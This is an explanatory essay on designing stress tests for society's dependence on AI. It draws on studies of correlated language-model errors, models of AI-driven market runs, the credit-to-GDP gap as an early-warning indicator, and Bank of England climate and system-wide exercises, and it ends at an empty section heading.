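Research on language models suggests that different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models on one set of tests, 71 on another, and 20 on rating CVs. Pairs of models often gave the same answer even when both were wrong. Some of this agreement is easy to explain, for example when one model is a modified version of another. However, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and the researchers knew of no public link between them. More accurate models also had more similar errors, which is worrying if organisations tend to switch to the most accurate ones.

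*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that errors rise and fall together perfectly. The result was about the same after the researchers removed questions whose answers the models might have seen in training. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters, but the comparison is rough because that range comes from earlier work, not from people answering the same questions. Events that surprise everyone would also raise the correlation among people.

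The difference greatly affects how much additional forecasters help. If *n* forecasters are unbiased and equally accurate, and each pair's errors have correlation *k*, the expected squared error of their average forecast is k + (1 − k)/n times that of a single forecaster. With three forecasters, averaging cuts the squared error by 53% if the correlation is 0.2, but by only 15% if it is 0.77.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar problem in multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The paper attributes the vote's low score to shared errors. Votes from weaker models probably lowered it too, so the 87% figure is more direct evidence that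 the models share errors.

All three studies used exam questions, forecasts or CVs, not services that people depend on. They also cover errors rather than outages. Two models that make very similar errors may run in separate data centres and be unlikely to go down on the same day, so a second supplier may protect well against an outage but poorly against bad advice. A stress test should assess the two risks separately.

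### AI traders who run together

Financial markets are a natural place to study shared failures, because traders who react the same way move the prices everyone else sees. Two recent models describe what might happen if AI made many of the trading decisions.

*Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024, revised 2025) models a market under stress in which every investor must either run (sell or withdraw money) or stay. Some investors are people and the rest are AI systems, which the model treats as rational and self-interested. A crisis occurs if the share of investors who run is at least as large as the system's resilience, a number that investors can observe only imperfectly. Staying costs *c* and earns *b* only if there is no crisis, while running costs and earns nothing. In the model, a run occurs when resilience is below *c/b*.

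They consider three advantages of AI. Better private information does not move the threshold, but it makes runs more complete below it and unnecessary selling rarer above it. Shared information makes it easier for investors to coordinate, so that the same market could either stay calm or suffer a run, depending on what investors expect of each other. Speed moves the threshold itself. If people who try to run succeed with probability *p*, AI always succeeds, and AI makes up a share *m* of investors, the threshold becomes

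(c/b) × [(1 − m)p + m]

Suppose c/b is 0.5 and people succeed 60% of the time. With no AI, the threshold is 0.3. If half the investors are AI, the threshold rises to 0.4, so a system with a resilience of 0.35 is no longer safe. Investors run sooner because they know others can get out faster.

Danielsson and Uthemann think AI will probably make ordinary days calmer and crises worse. They estimate nothing from data, so their model shows how this could happen but not how likely it is. Their result about speed also depends on AI systems always managing to sell in time, which may be optimistic if they all try at once and nobody wants to buy. They suggest that supervisors' AI systems could query banks' systems about how they would respond to a shock, as a faster version of the Bank of England's system-wide exercises.

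The limited experimental evidence on herding, in which traders follow others and ignore their own information, is more reassuring. Hansen and Lee (2025) ran a classic laboratory herding experiment on language models. The models relied on their own information more than people had, although instructions to maximise profit could lead them to herd. However, AI traders that share an error from the start can still all sell at the same moment, even if each follows its own analysis.

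Meng and Chen (2026), in a paper also titled *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, build the other model on this kind of partly shared error among AI traders. They assume that the resulting prices affect the real value of companies, for instance by making it harder for them to borrow. Developers then retrain AI on data that include those effects, which makes its earlier predictions look better than they were. People who rely on AI also lose skill, which makes it difficult to go back to working without it.

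Their main formula combines the share of institutions using AI (φ), the correlation of AI signals (ρ), the strength of the feedback from prices to real values (β), and how far a trade moves the price (λ′):

r = φρβ / λ′

Extreme losses are then 1/(1 − *r*) times as large as they would be without AI. Meng and Chen estimate that *r* is between 0.15 and 0.35, which gives a multiplier between 1.18 and 1.54.

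| Quantity | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of US investment managers' portfolios (1 means identical) | 0.089 in 2013–16, 0.100 in 2016–22 | Observed in regulatory filings |
| Overlap of managers' ten largest holdings | 38%, then 52% | Observed in the same filings |
| Share of institutions using AI (φ) | 0.70 | Inferred from portfolios becoming more alike |
| Correlation of AI signals (ρ) | 0.60 | Inferred from differences in returns, with an assumption about how noisy AI and human signals are |
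| Feedback from prices (β) | 0.28 | Inferred from how long prices stay away from analysts' estimates |
| Rate at which people lose skill | 0.02 | Taken from research on memory and skill |
| Increase in extreme losses | 18% to 54% | Calculated from the model |
| Minute-by-minute behaviour in past crashes | For example, an 8.5% fall in 15 minutes in the 2024 Tokyo crash | Generated by the model |

Meng and Chen mostly observed that portfolios became somewhat more alike. AI may have contributed, but so may index funds and the growth of a few giant technology companies. They run several tests for other explanations and accept that they cannot rule them all out. Their estimate of AI use is also partly circular, because they infer it from the same rise in similarity that AI use is supposed to explain. They call the feedback figure the least certain of the main estimates, because ordinary learning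 by investors could produce the same pattern.

The paper says that AI speeds up the growth of risk by making markets thinner, so that they absorb trades less easily. But in its equations, λ′ falls as more institutions use AI, so a given trade moves the price less. Because the paper defines λ as the inverse of market depth, this implies a deeper market. The direction of this effect needs clarifying before anyone relies on the multiplier.

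Meng and Chen propose a "Macroprudential AI Stress Test" for finance. Supervisors would assume a large error common to many AI systems, measure how similar the systems are, follow the effects through prices and back again, and require more capital from firms whose models are highly correlated. They also suggest tracking the danger between tests with an AI Monoculture Index, equal to φ × ρ × β. Their estimates give a value of about 0.12. The index leaves out λ′, so the same value could correspond to a multiplier of 1.18 if λ′ were 0.78, or 1.54 if λ′ were 0.34.

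Assuming a shared error and tracing its effects would work just as well outside finance, but the index would not, because it is a product and is therefore zero whenever feedback is zero. If every GP surgery in a region used the same AI model and an update made it miss a common cancer, the error might not move any prices or create the kind of feedback that β measures. The index would then be zero even though patients across the region were going undiagnosed.

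## Early-warning indicators

Between stress tests, supervisors need a way to tell whether risk is growing and how severe the next scenario should be. Meng and Chen proposed their AI Monoculture Index for this purpose. Central banks use early-warning indicators, statistics that tend to rise in the years before a crisis. They have good reason to, because their stress tests missed the 2008 crisis.

### Why stress tests gave no warning in 2008

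On 19 August 2008 the International Monetary Fund wrote of Iceland's banks that "stress tests suggest that the system is resilient". The country's three largest banks collapsed within two months. Borio, Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2012) open *Stress-testing macro stress testing* with this example and say they know of no system-wide test before the crisis that found the weaknesses building up.

They partly blamed the models, which economists had estimated mostly from calm periods. Most models assumed that a shock twice as large would do roughly twice the damage. The models also left out most of the feedback, such as forced sales. In such models, only an enormous shock causes serious losses, even if the system is already unstable.

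The usual stress scenario also puts events in the wrong order. It starts with a recession and looks for bank failures, but across 43 banking crises in 30 countries, the economy on average shrank only after the crisis had begun. *Macro stress tests and crises* (Alfaro and Drehmann, 2009) found that the vast majority of scenarios based on past data were too mild unless the economy was already weak.

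New products made matters worse because they had little history. Banks often assumed that asset-backed securities, which are bonds that pay out from a pool of loans such as mortgages, would behave like company bonds with the same credit rating. Borio and colleagues reconstructed a common type of pre-crisis test for these securities, starting in February 2007. The test looks very harsh. In it, defaults match the worst ever recorded for company bonds, essentially those of the Great Depression, and the remaining bonds lose three times as much value as in their worst year since 1990. For every rating except the highest, the actual outcome was far worse than the test.

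Even a test that found a problem might not have persuaded anyone. The gap between two short-term interest rates that banks watch closely was usually 0.10 to 0.15 percentage points before the crisis, then rose above 3 points. Borio and colleagues doubt that anyone would have taken a scenario with such a rise seriously during the boom.

"Stress-Testing Macro Stress Testing: Does It Live Up to Expectations?" concludes that stress tests are poor at finding weaknesses in calm times but can be very useful once a crisis has started, as they were in 2009. A well-run test can help at any time by getting economists, supervisors and bankers to work from the same scenario, and by revealing which data nobody has collected.

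A test of dependence on AI would currently take place in calm times, before any crisis has shown where the weak points are. AI services also have even less of a track record than mortgage bonds had in 2007. If the first such test found no serious problem, that would offer only limited reassurance.

Borio and colleagues suggest using early-warning indicators to decide how severe a stress test should be. When the indicators rise, supervisors would choose a more severe scenario and examine reassuring results more closely.

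### The credit-to-GDP gap

The best-known of these indicators is the credit-to-GDP gap. To calculate it, economists add up what households and non-financial companies owe, divide by GDP, and subtract the long-run trend of that ratio. If credit is 150% of GDP and the trend is 142%, the gap is 8 percentage points.

The trend comes from the Hodrick-Prescott filter, a method for drawing a smooth line through uneven data. If c_t is the ratio in quarter *t* and μ_t is the trend, the filter finds the trend that minimises

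Σ (c_t − μ_t)² + λ Σ [(μ_{t+1} − μ_t) − (μ_t − μ_{t−1})]²

The first sum grows as the trend moves away from the data, and the second grows as the trend bends. A larger λ therefore gives a straighter line. Economists normally set λ at 1,600 for business cycles in quarterly data. For credit they use 400,000, because they think credit cycles last about four times as long, and the usual conversion gives 1,600 × 4⁴ = 409,600. Each quarter they recalculate the trend using only the data available by then.

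The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) sets out how to turn the gap into a suggested buffer. The suggested buffer is zero below a gap of 2 points, then rises in a straight line to a maximum of 2.5% of risk-weighted assets at a gap of 10 points. A gap of 8 points gives 2.5% × (8 − 2)/8, or about 1.9%, so the invented bank with $1,000 million of loans would need about $19 million more equity. The Committee expects authorities to start from this number and then use their own judgement.

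### Hits and false alarms

An indicator needs a threshold above which it counts as a warning. A lower threshold catches more crises but produces more false alarms. Drehmann, Borio and Tsatsaronis measured this trade-off in a 2011 study by testing the credit gap against 36 banking crises. They counted a warning as correct if a crisis began within three years.

| Threshold for the gap | Crises with a warning | Other quarters with a false alarm | Noise-to-signal ratio |
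|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 89% | 38% | 0.43 |
| 6 points | 75% | 21% | 0.28 |
| 10 points | 67% | 11% | 0.16 |
| 14 points | 42% | 5% | 0.13 |

The noise-to-signal ratio is the false-alarm rate divided by the hit rate. At 10 points, it is 11% divided by 67%, or 0.16 (the study used unrounded figures). An indicator that gave warnings at random would have a ratio of about 1.

The ratio keeps falling as the threshold rises, but at 14 points the indicator misses more than half the crises. The researchers therefore looked for the lowest ratio among thresholds that caught at least two-thirds of crises. By this standard the gap did better than growth in GDP, credit, money, share prices or property prices. Bank profits were among the worst indicators, with a ratio well above 0.7, because banks are usually profitable just before a crisis.

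The right threshold depends on how a supervisor weighs a missed crisis against a needless restriction on lending. Researchers can compare indicators without settling that question by plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold, which gives the ROC curve. The area under the curve is 1 for a perfect indicator and 0.5 for one no better than chance. Joining the four points in the table and the two extremes, never warning and always warning, with straight lines gives an area of about 0.84.

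*The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* (Drehmann and Tsatsaronis, 2014) used the area under the ROC curve to compare six indicators across 26 countries between 1980 and 2012. The credit-to-GDP gap did best from five to two years before a crisis. Closer to the crisis, the best indicator was the debt service ratio, the share of income that borrowers spend on interest and repayments.

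Even a good indicator gives many false alarms when crises are rare. Suppose a country has a banking crisis every 25 years. If we leave out the two years after each crisis, as the 2011 study did, there are 3 years in which a warning would be correct and 20 in which it would be false. With a threshold of 10 points, we should expect about 2.2 years of false alarms (11% of 20) and at most 2 years of correct warnings (67% of 3). The odds that a crisis will follow within three years of a warning are therefore roughly even at best.

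Acting on such a warning may still be worthwhile, because a crisis costs much more than a false alarm. Döme and Sigmund (2025), in *From Official Guidelines to Practice*, calculate that if European authorities had followed the Basel guide before 2007, banks would have built up enough capital to cover the €240 billion that governments later spent supporting them. They also find that European authorities do not follow the guide today.

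### Problems with the trend

The main criticism of the credit gap is that nobody knows the trend at the time. Edge and Meisenzahl (2011), in *The unreliability of credit-to-GDP ratio gaps in real-time*, compared the gaps that American officials would have calculated each quarter with the gaps calculated from all the data up to 2010. The revisions were about as large as the gaps themselves. Most of the revision came from new data changing the estimated trend for earlier years, and little came from corrections to the credit and GDP figures. Of the quarters in which the gap first appeared to be in the top tenth of its range, at most 40% were still there in the later estimate, whichever method they used to estimate the trend.

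Edge and Meisenzahl treat the warnings in late 2001 and mid-2003 as false alarms and estimate how much acting on them could have reduced lending. If regulators had required a buffer of 2% in 2001, and banks had wanted a further 1% as a safety margin, banks would have been $58.8 billion short of capital. An earlier study they cite found that banks cut lending by $1.86 for each dollar of missing capital. At that rate, lending would have fallen by about $109 billion just after a recession.

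Drehmann and Tsatsaronis reply that a gap calculated with later data predicts crises less well than the original estimate, except in the year before a crisis. This seems to answer the criticism if the gap is used to predict crises. The recalculated gap probably does worse because the later data include the boom itself. American credit kept growing quickly after 2003, so a trend estimated in 2010 has a higher value for 2003 and makes credit that year look more normal. The crisis began in 2007, so the 2003 warning may have been early rather than false. The 2001 warning is harder to defend. Edge and Meisenzahl are still right that the gap is a poor measure of excess credit.

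The gap is also slow to show that conditions have changed. It usually stays high for a year or two after a crisis begins, partly because GDP falls and pushes up the ratio. A supervisor who followed it mechanically would make banks keep their buffers just when they needed to use them. The Basel Committee accepts that the trend does not capture turning points well, and advises authorities to release the buffer promptly on other evidence. Drehmann and colleagues recommend credit spreads, the extra interest that riskier borrowers pay, because these jump when financial stress begins. Spreads are of little use during the build-up because they tend to be low in a boom.

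A long boom causes the opposite problem, because the trend eventually catches up. In the Netherlands, the gap was high enough to give a warning from 1998 to 2004, but the crisis came in 2008. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Range of practices in implementing a positive cycle neutral countercyclical capital buffer* reports that a growing number of countries now keep the buffer above zero even in normal times. This makes them less reliant on getting the timing right.

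### Candidate indicators of dependence on AI

Financial authorities have begun to look for indicators of reliance on AI. In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates their work internationally, published *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector*. The report identifies direct indicators of AI use and proxies for it. It also examines how essential AI suppliers are to financial institutions, how concentrated those suppliers are, and how easily institutions could replace them. According to the report, competition in hardware has increased, but global technology companies now control more parts of the supply chain.

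According to Insurance Journal's *AI's Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025), the Board said this monitoring was at an "early stage". The Board found reliance on outside suppliers particularly hard to track because data are limited and the suppliers are not transparent. Financial authorities already collect detailed information from banks, so tracking the same reliance in hospitals or schools will probably be harder.

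*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) warns that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and government, so it proposes a broader set of measures. The table includes several of them.

| Possible indicator | What a rise would suggest | What it would not show |
|---|---|---|
| Share of firms that tell the US Census Bureau they use AI | AI is spreading, and in which industries | Whether those firms could manage without it |
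| Supplier concentration | One supplier's failure would affect more organisations | Whether rival suppliers rely on the same model or cloud company |
| Share of decisions made without human review | More errors would get through | Whether the remaining reviews are careful |
| Time since staff last worked without AI | Staff are losing practice | How much work they could still do, and how well |
| AI's share of GDP, or spending by AI without supervision | People directly control less economic activity | Whether the results are good for people |
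| Share of popular content made mainly by AI | AI has more influence on culture | Whether that content changes what people believe |
| Complexity of legislation | Fewer people can understand the law | Whether AI is the cause |

The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey is the most practical starting point, because the Bureau already asks a large sample of American businesses about AI every two weeks. But the survey, like the European figures on AI use, counts light and heavy users alike, and it leaves out government agencies. The figure could also jump if the Bureau changed the wording of its question.

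Supplier concentration is easy to calculate once someone has the data. Economists often use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the market shares. Ten equal suppliers score 0.10. If one supplier has 60% of the market and four others have 10% each, the score is 0.40. The score also depends on where in the supply chain we measure concentration. If five of the ten equal suppliers build on one AI model and five on another, the score for models is 0.50, which is the relevant score for assessing the effect of a model failure.

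Human review is harder to measure. Suppose technicians at a laboratory used to correct 5% of an AI's readings and now correct 1%. The AI may have improved, or the technicians may have stopped checking them carefully. The laboratory could find out by inserting readings it knows are wrong and counting how many the technicians catch.

The time since staff last worked without AI is probably the closest of these indicators to what a stress test needs, and it would take little effort to record. However, a surgery could score well by switching off its AI for one quiet afternoon a year, and we would still know little about how it would cope without it for a month.

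The indicators that Kulveit and colleagues propose mostly concern who controls decisions, so they would be more useful for detecting harm that occurs while AI is working than for predicting the damage from an outage. Some would also give warning late. Workers' share of American GDP has stayed at around 60% for over a century, so a large and lasting fall would be striking, but by then many firms might already have lost the people who could do the work without AI.

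### Why adoption figures are not enough

Rising AI adoption can mean that people are better off, more exposed to a failure, or both. Suppose two surgeries each saw 100 patients a week before they adopted AI, and each now sees 120. If the AI fails, the first can still see 100 because it has kept its staff and their skills, but the second can see only 60, which is 40 fewer than before it adopted AI. Both would appear in a survey as AI users, and both have raised their output by 20%, so neither measure shows the difference in their exposure.

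To tell these surgeries apart, a supervisor would need to know what each does with AI and what it could do without it. Kulveit and colleagues leave open the similar question of how to distinguish AI that adds to people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence.

Economists face this problem with credit too. Lending may grow quickly because a poor country is developing a useful banking system, and Drehmann and Tsatsaronis accept that the credit gap cannot always distinguish this from a dangerous boom. But economists could at least learn from past booms that ended badly how fast lending can usually grow before it becomes dangerous.

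### No crises to learn from

No comparable set of crises exists for dependence on AI. Even with the 36 crises in the 2011 study, a measured hit rate of 67% would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points if the crises were independent. The true margin is probably wider, because several of them were part of the same international crisis in 2007–08. For emerging economies, Drehmann and Tsatsaronis had no more than ten crises to work with, and they think this is the likely reason the credit-to-GDP gap was barely better than chance at predicting crises more than three years ahead.

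With fewer events, almost any indicator could look good. Suppose there had been three AI dependence crises. An indicator that rises before only 37% of crises would have about a 1 in 20 chance of rising before all three. Researchers who tried 20 such indicators could expect to find one with a perfect record.

The data series are also too short. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis support a rule of thumb that the credit gap should be used only with at least ten years of data. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so a series on the use of such systems could not meet that standard until late 2032.

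Ordinary outages are probably the best substitute for crises, because AI services already fail from time to time, usually for minutes or hours. Suppose an AI service shared by 100 surgeries goes down for two hours. That one outage would provide 100 observations, and if the surgeries that had gone longest without practice lost the most appointments, that would be evidence that the indicator measures vulnerability to outages.

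The effect of a month-long outage is hard to estimate from a two-hour one. After a short outage, staff can catch up by working late, so even a very dependent surgery might lose almost nothing. A supervisor who simply multiplied the two-hour loss would repeat the mistake of the stress tests before 2008, which relied on what had happened in calm times.

Near misses are another possible source of evidence. A pharmacist might notice that an AI system has recommended ten times the right dose and correct it before the patient takes anything. Airlines and regulators have long collected near-miss reports. But a fall in reports could be a bad sign, because a pharmacy that has stopped checking would have no near misses to report.

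Other technologies have had longer interruptions. In 2021 a cyberattack forced Ireland's health service to shut down its computers, and many hospitals worked on paper for weeks. Cases like this can show how backlogs grow and which services fail first. But they may understate the harm of losing AI, because the Irish doctors had lost their records and test systems but still knew how to make a diagnosis. Doctors who had relied on AI for diagnosis for ten years might have lost that skill.

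These substitutes could show which organisations are likely to cope worst and whether they are becoming more fragile. That would be enough for the use Borio and colleagues recommend. If surgeries in one region had last worked without AI three years ago, for example, a supervisor could test that region first and assume a longer outage. But there is no record from which to estimate a danger level like the credit gap's 10 points, so an authority would have to set one by deciding how much disruption people should have to accept.

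## Choosing the scenario: lessons from climate and system-wide exercises

A supervisor who decides to assume a longer AI outage still has to choose how long it lasts, which services stop, and what else is going wrong. Economists designing a test of banks can base the scenario on past recessions. They had no such record when they designed exercises for climate change, or for a crisis that spreads through pension funds and hedge funds as well as banks. Those exercises are therefore better models than the American test of 2009 for a first test of dependence on AI.

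### Severe but plausible

Regulators usually want a scenario to be "severe but plausible", meaning bad enough to expose weaknesses and believable enough that managers take it seriously. The phrase does not correspond to a fixed probability, and a severe scenario need not be worse than past shocks on every measure. The Bank of England's *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026), an exercise on investment funds that lend to companies or buy them outright, compares its scenario with past crises and earlier tests. British output falls by 4%, less than in the earlier shocks, but recovers more slowly, growing only 0.7% a year from the third year to the fifth. Share prices fall by 35%, and the Bank's interest rate rises to 7%.

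Because new technology can change what is plausible, a scenario that seemed far-fetched two years ago may now be reasonable. The Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* warns that frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) may make faster and more widespread cyber disruption credible enough for firms to plan for.

Supervisors also have to decide what happens after a bad result. In a pass-fail test like the American one, a bank that falls below the hurdle must raise capital. An exploratory exercise has no hurdle and no automatic consequence, so firms have less reason to hide bad news, and supervisors can include losses that nobody yet knows how to estimate well. But firms can also read the findings and do nothing. A first test of dependence on AI would probably have to be exploratory, because nobody has agreed on a hurdle.

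### Thirty years of climate change

The Bank of England ran its first exploratory exercise on climate risk in 2021 and 2022. Seven large banks and building societies took part, along with life insurers and general insurers. The banks accounted for about 70% of bank lending to British households and businesses. Each firm estimated its losses in three 30-year scenarios. The table draws on the Bank of England's *Results of the 2021 Climate Biennial Exploratory Scenario (CBES)* (2022).

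| Scenario | Carbon price per tonne in the UK and EU | Warming by the end | Banks' loan losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early action | Rises from about $30 to almost $900 | 1.8°C | Rise, but the climate-related part is about a quarter smaller than with late action |
| Late action | Stays at $30 until 2030, then rises to over $1,000 | 1.8°C | More than double |
| No additional action | No new climate policies | 3.3°C | Just over 50% above normal |

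The Bank chose two different routes to a low-carbon economy and one scenario in which the transition fails, so that firms could compare the cost of changing policy with the cost of a hotter climate. It did not present the scenarios as forecasts.

Firms had to assume that their loans and investments stayed as they were at the end of 2020. This made the results easier to compare and stopped banks from reducing their projected losses by promising to sell their riskiest loans in time. It also probably made the projected losses too large, since no bank would keep lending to a failing coal mine for 30 years. The Bank separately asked firms what they would do in response.

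On average, climate losses reduced firms' annual profits by about 10% to 15%. Late action cost the banks an extra £110 billion or so, about 40% of it in the first five years after policy changed, or roughly £9 billion a year. Spread evenly over all 30 years, the losses would have been less than £4 billion a year. The Bank judged that firms could bear the cost of moving to a low-carbon economy without serious damage to their capital, but warned that concentrated losses would do more damage.

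These figures are very uncertain. When several firms estimated losses on the same corporate customers, the highest estimates were on average about ten times the lowest. Many firms could not estimate flood damage to their customers' buildings because they did not know where the buildings were.

The most useful results were about how firms would respond. General insurers said they would raise premiums or stop covering some homes, and their answers implied that about 7% of the households they insured could lose cover if governments took no further action. Banks would then be reluctant to lend against those homes. The insurers would protect themselves by passing the loss to their customers. A surgery could likewise protect itself in an AI outage by turning patients away, so a test that measured only whether surgeries stayed in business would miss most of the harm.

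The Bank decided in advance not to use the exercise to set capital requirements. It had not tried to measure the full effect on firms' income and capital, and it had left out some risks, such as banks' trading losses. It also argued that capital is the wrong tool for dealing with the causes of climate change. Extra equity does not lower emissions, though it can help a bank survive a flood.

This second argument applies less well to AI, because if an authority required surgeries to keep staff in practice, the requirement would itself reduce the surgeries' dependence.

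### Other central banks and the critics

The European Central Bank ran its own climate test in 2022. It questioned 104 banks, and 41 of them projected combined losses of about €70 billion across three short scenarios: a disorderly rise in carbon prices over three years, a year of drought and heat, and a severe flood. The ECB said this figure significantly understated the risk, partly because the scenarios did not include a wider recession and the banks had assessed only some of their loans. In its 30-year scenarios, the ECB let banks change their lending over time, which the Bank of England had not allowed in its loss estimates. The ECB did not turn the results directly into capital requirements either.

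In the Federal Reserve's narrower pilot exercise of 2023, six of the largest American banks estimated how a severe hurricane in the Northeast would affect their property loans, and how two paths for climate policy would affect other lending over ten years. In 2024 the Federal Reserve reported that the banks often lacked basic information, such as how well insured a building was. It did not publish each bank's losses.

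Critics objected most to how mild the projected damage was. In the Bank of England's exercise, banks lost less in a world that warmed by 3.3°C than in one where governments acted late. The headline results alone might lead a reader to conclude that doing nothing was cheaper. *The Emperor's New Climate Scenarios* (Trust, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) argued that many climate models used in finance give implausibly mild results for a very hot world because they leave out tipping points, such as the collapse of an ice sheet, and knock-on effects, such as mass migration.

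The Bank had accepted part of this criticism when it published its results. It said that the no-action scenario left out migration and conflict, and that the damage would keep growing after the 30 years ended. Its staff calculated that British insurers' losses could be as much as four times what the insurers had submitted. But the Bank had also made that scenario harsher by including warming that would otherwise arrive only later in the century, after the 30 years. The criticism therefore seems right about what the models left out, but it would be unfair to call the Bank's scenario gentle.

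The later dispute over the damage function, the formula that converts warming into lost output, is harder to settle. Central banks share climate scenarios through the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS) to give supervisors a common starting point, as the Bank of England's *Key elements of the 2021 Biennial Exploratory Scenario* explains. In 2024 the network adopted a damage function from Kotz, Levermann and Wenz, whose paper in *Nature* projected that climate change would cut world income by 19% by about 2050, and losses in the shared scenarios rose sharply. Other economists then found that faulty data from Uzbekistan had a large effect on the estimates. Without Uzbekistan, the projected loss by 2100 under high emissions fell from 62% to 23%.

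*Nature* retracted the paper in December 2025. Its authors had corrected the data and changed their method, and their new estimate for 2050 was 17%, close to the original but much more uncertain. Defenders of the scenarios can fairly say that the older damage functions probably underestimated the damage. Still, one paper had affected risk estimates at many central banks at once, a small example of the shared exposure that central banks look for in other institutions.

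By 2026 the main central banks had taken different approaches to climate risk. The Federal Reserve left the network in January 2025, and that October it and other American regulators withdrew their climate guidance for large banks. The Bank of England now puts more weight on scenario analysis that banks and insurers run themselves, under expectations it updated in December 2025.

A test of dependence on AI would need its own version of the damage function, to describe how quickly people lose the ability to work without AI. There is much less evidence for such a function than there is on how temperature affects output. Using several functions and publishing the range of results would be safer than choosing one.

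### When everyone's plan depends on someone else's

In the climate exercise, each firm mostly worked out its own losses. The Bank of England's *System-wide exploratory scenario*, launched in June 2023, was designed to show what would happen if all the firms carried out their plans at once. The Bank of England (2024) called it the world's first exercise of its kind. About 50 firms took part, including banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds and asset managers (Financial Institutions News, *BoE publishes system-wide stress test results*, 2024).

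The Bank had a recent reason for wanting such an exercise. In September 2022 the price of British government bonds fell so fast that many pension funds had to sell bonds to raise cash, which pushed prices down further until the Bank began buying. The funds' strategy had made sense for each of them, much like portfolio insurance in 1987.

The scenario in the new exercise was a sudden fall in the prices of government and company bonds, made worse by the default of a hedge fund. Each firm told the Bank how much cash it would need and how it would get it. The Bank then compared the answers to see whether they were compatible, since a firm could borrow £1 billion only if someone else planned to lend it. After the first round, the Bank told firms how others had responded and how markets had moved as a result, and asked whether they would change their plans.

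An invented example shows why the second round matters. Suppose three pension funds each plan to borrow £2 billion from banks, while the banks plan to lend only £3 billion in total. Each fund's plan looks sound on its own, but the banks won't lend enough for all three. In the second round, the funds learn that they will get only half the money, so they decide to sell a total of £3 billion of company bonds instead. Other investors plan to buy only £1 billion at the current price. The price must then fall until more buyers appear or some funds stop selling, and a fund that needed no cash at the start may now be in trouble too.

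In the real exercise, some funds and other non-bank firms similarly expected to raise cash through repo, which is short-term borrowing against bonds, but banks were unwilling to lend as much as these firms had assumed. Hedge Fund Law Report's *Bank of England's First System-Wide Exploratory Scenario Involved Hedge Fund Default* notes that the system proved largely resilient, but that this mistake could have made the shock worse under slightly different conditions. According to Bloomberg's *Non-Banks Are Underprepared for Times of Crisis, BOE Warns* (2024), the Bank warned that hedge funds, asset managers and pension providers could be "underprepared" for a crisis.

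No firm could have discovered this by testing itself, because each firm's mistake was about what other firms would do.

Firms write their answers over weeks, with no money at stake, and may behave differently in a crisis that gives them an hour to decide. Two rounds may also be too few, because the second set of plans can clash just as the first did. But the method suits a test of dependence on AI, because it only needs each organisation to say honestly what it would do and whose help it would need. It can be used without a history of past crises or a table of exact dependencies.

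### What regulators have tried for AI

In January 2026 the Treasury Committee, a group of MPs who oversee financial policy, called for AI-specific stress tests. Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs 'AI Stress Tests' for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026) reports that about three-quarters of British financial firms were using AI. The committee wanted the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how financial firms treat customers, to prepare firms for market shocks that automated systems might cause. Its chair, Meg Hillier, said she was not confident that the financial system was ready for a major AI incident.

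The Bank replied on 1 April. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) rejected the committee's charge of a "wait and see" approach but agreed that stress tests and scenarios were valuable for understanding AI. The Bank would make sure that its existing tests covered a wide range of AI scenarios and would add AI to its cyber and operational tests, but she did not promise a separate AI stress test. The Bank was also working on simulations of AI traders to find out when they might all sell together. Breeden judged that financial firms had not yet adopted more advanced kinds of AI in ways that threatened the whole system, although this could change quickly.

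In its July report, the Bank of England examined a scenario in which investors decide that AI companies will earn much less than hoped. American share prices fall by 45% over six quarters, and the extra interest that risky companies pay rises by 3.5 percentage points. British output falls by 2.2%, with about half of this fall coming from higher borrowing costs and over a third from lower share prices. The Bank concluded that British banks could cope, because they had already passed tests with harsher recessions. It added that the damage could have been greater if government bond markets had come under pressure, which did not happen in its analysis.

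The same report sketches three ways AI could affect cyberattacks on finance. In the best case, defenders find and fix software weaknesses faster than attackers can exploit them, although banks come to rely on a few AI companies to do so. In the middle case, large banks defend themselves well, but an attack on a shared supplier disrupts many firms at once, or the supplier shuts down its service as a precaution. In the worst case, attackers gain the advantage, and known but unfixed weaknesses accumulate across the system.

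The recession scenario in the private-markets exercise, which 46 firms joined voluntarily, also includes some AI elements. Shortages of computer parts contribute to the recession, AI companies lose value, and AI develops more slowly. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) cites an unnamed person familiar with the discussions, who said that turmoil caused by AI is one option for the Bank's next system-wide exercise. Two others said that the Bank had made no decision and was considering other topics. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank plans to include threats from advanced AI in a separate operational test in 2027.

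All of this work concerns what AI might do to banks, markets and payments, which is reasonable because testing doctors' surgeries isn't the Bank's job. But in the share-price scenario, AI disappoints and companies use less of it than investors expected. That is close to the opposite of a dependence scenario, where the danger arises if AI succeeds and most surgeries use it for everything they can. A country could therefore come through the Bank's scenario easily and still be unable to manage a month without AI.

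The middle cyber scenario is more relevant because a shared supplier fails, affecting many of its customers at once. The Bank of England has since become more worried about such links. In its November *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Bank said that common AI technologies and providers were contributing to deeper connections across the financial system. An authority could test dependence more widely by tracing the effects of the same supplier failure through hospitals, schools and councils.

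### Two scenarios for dependence on AI

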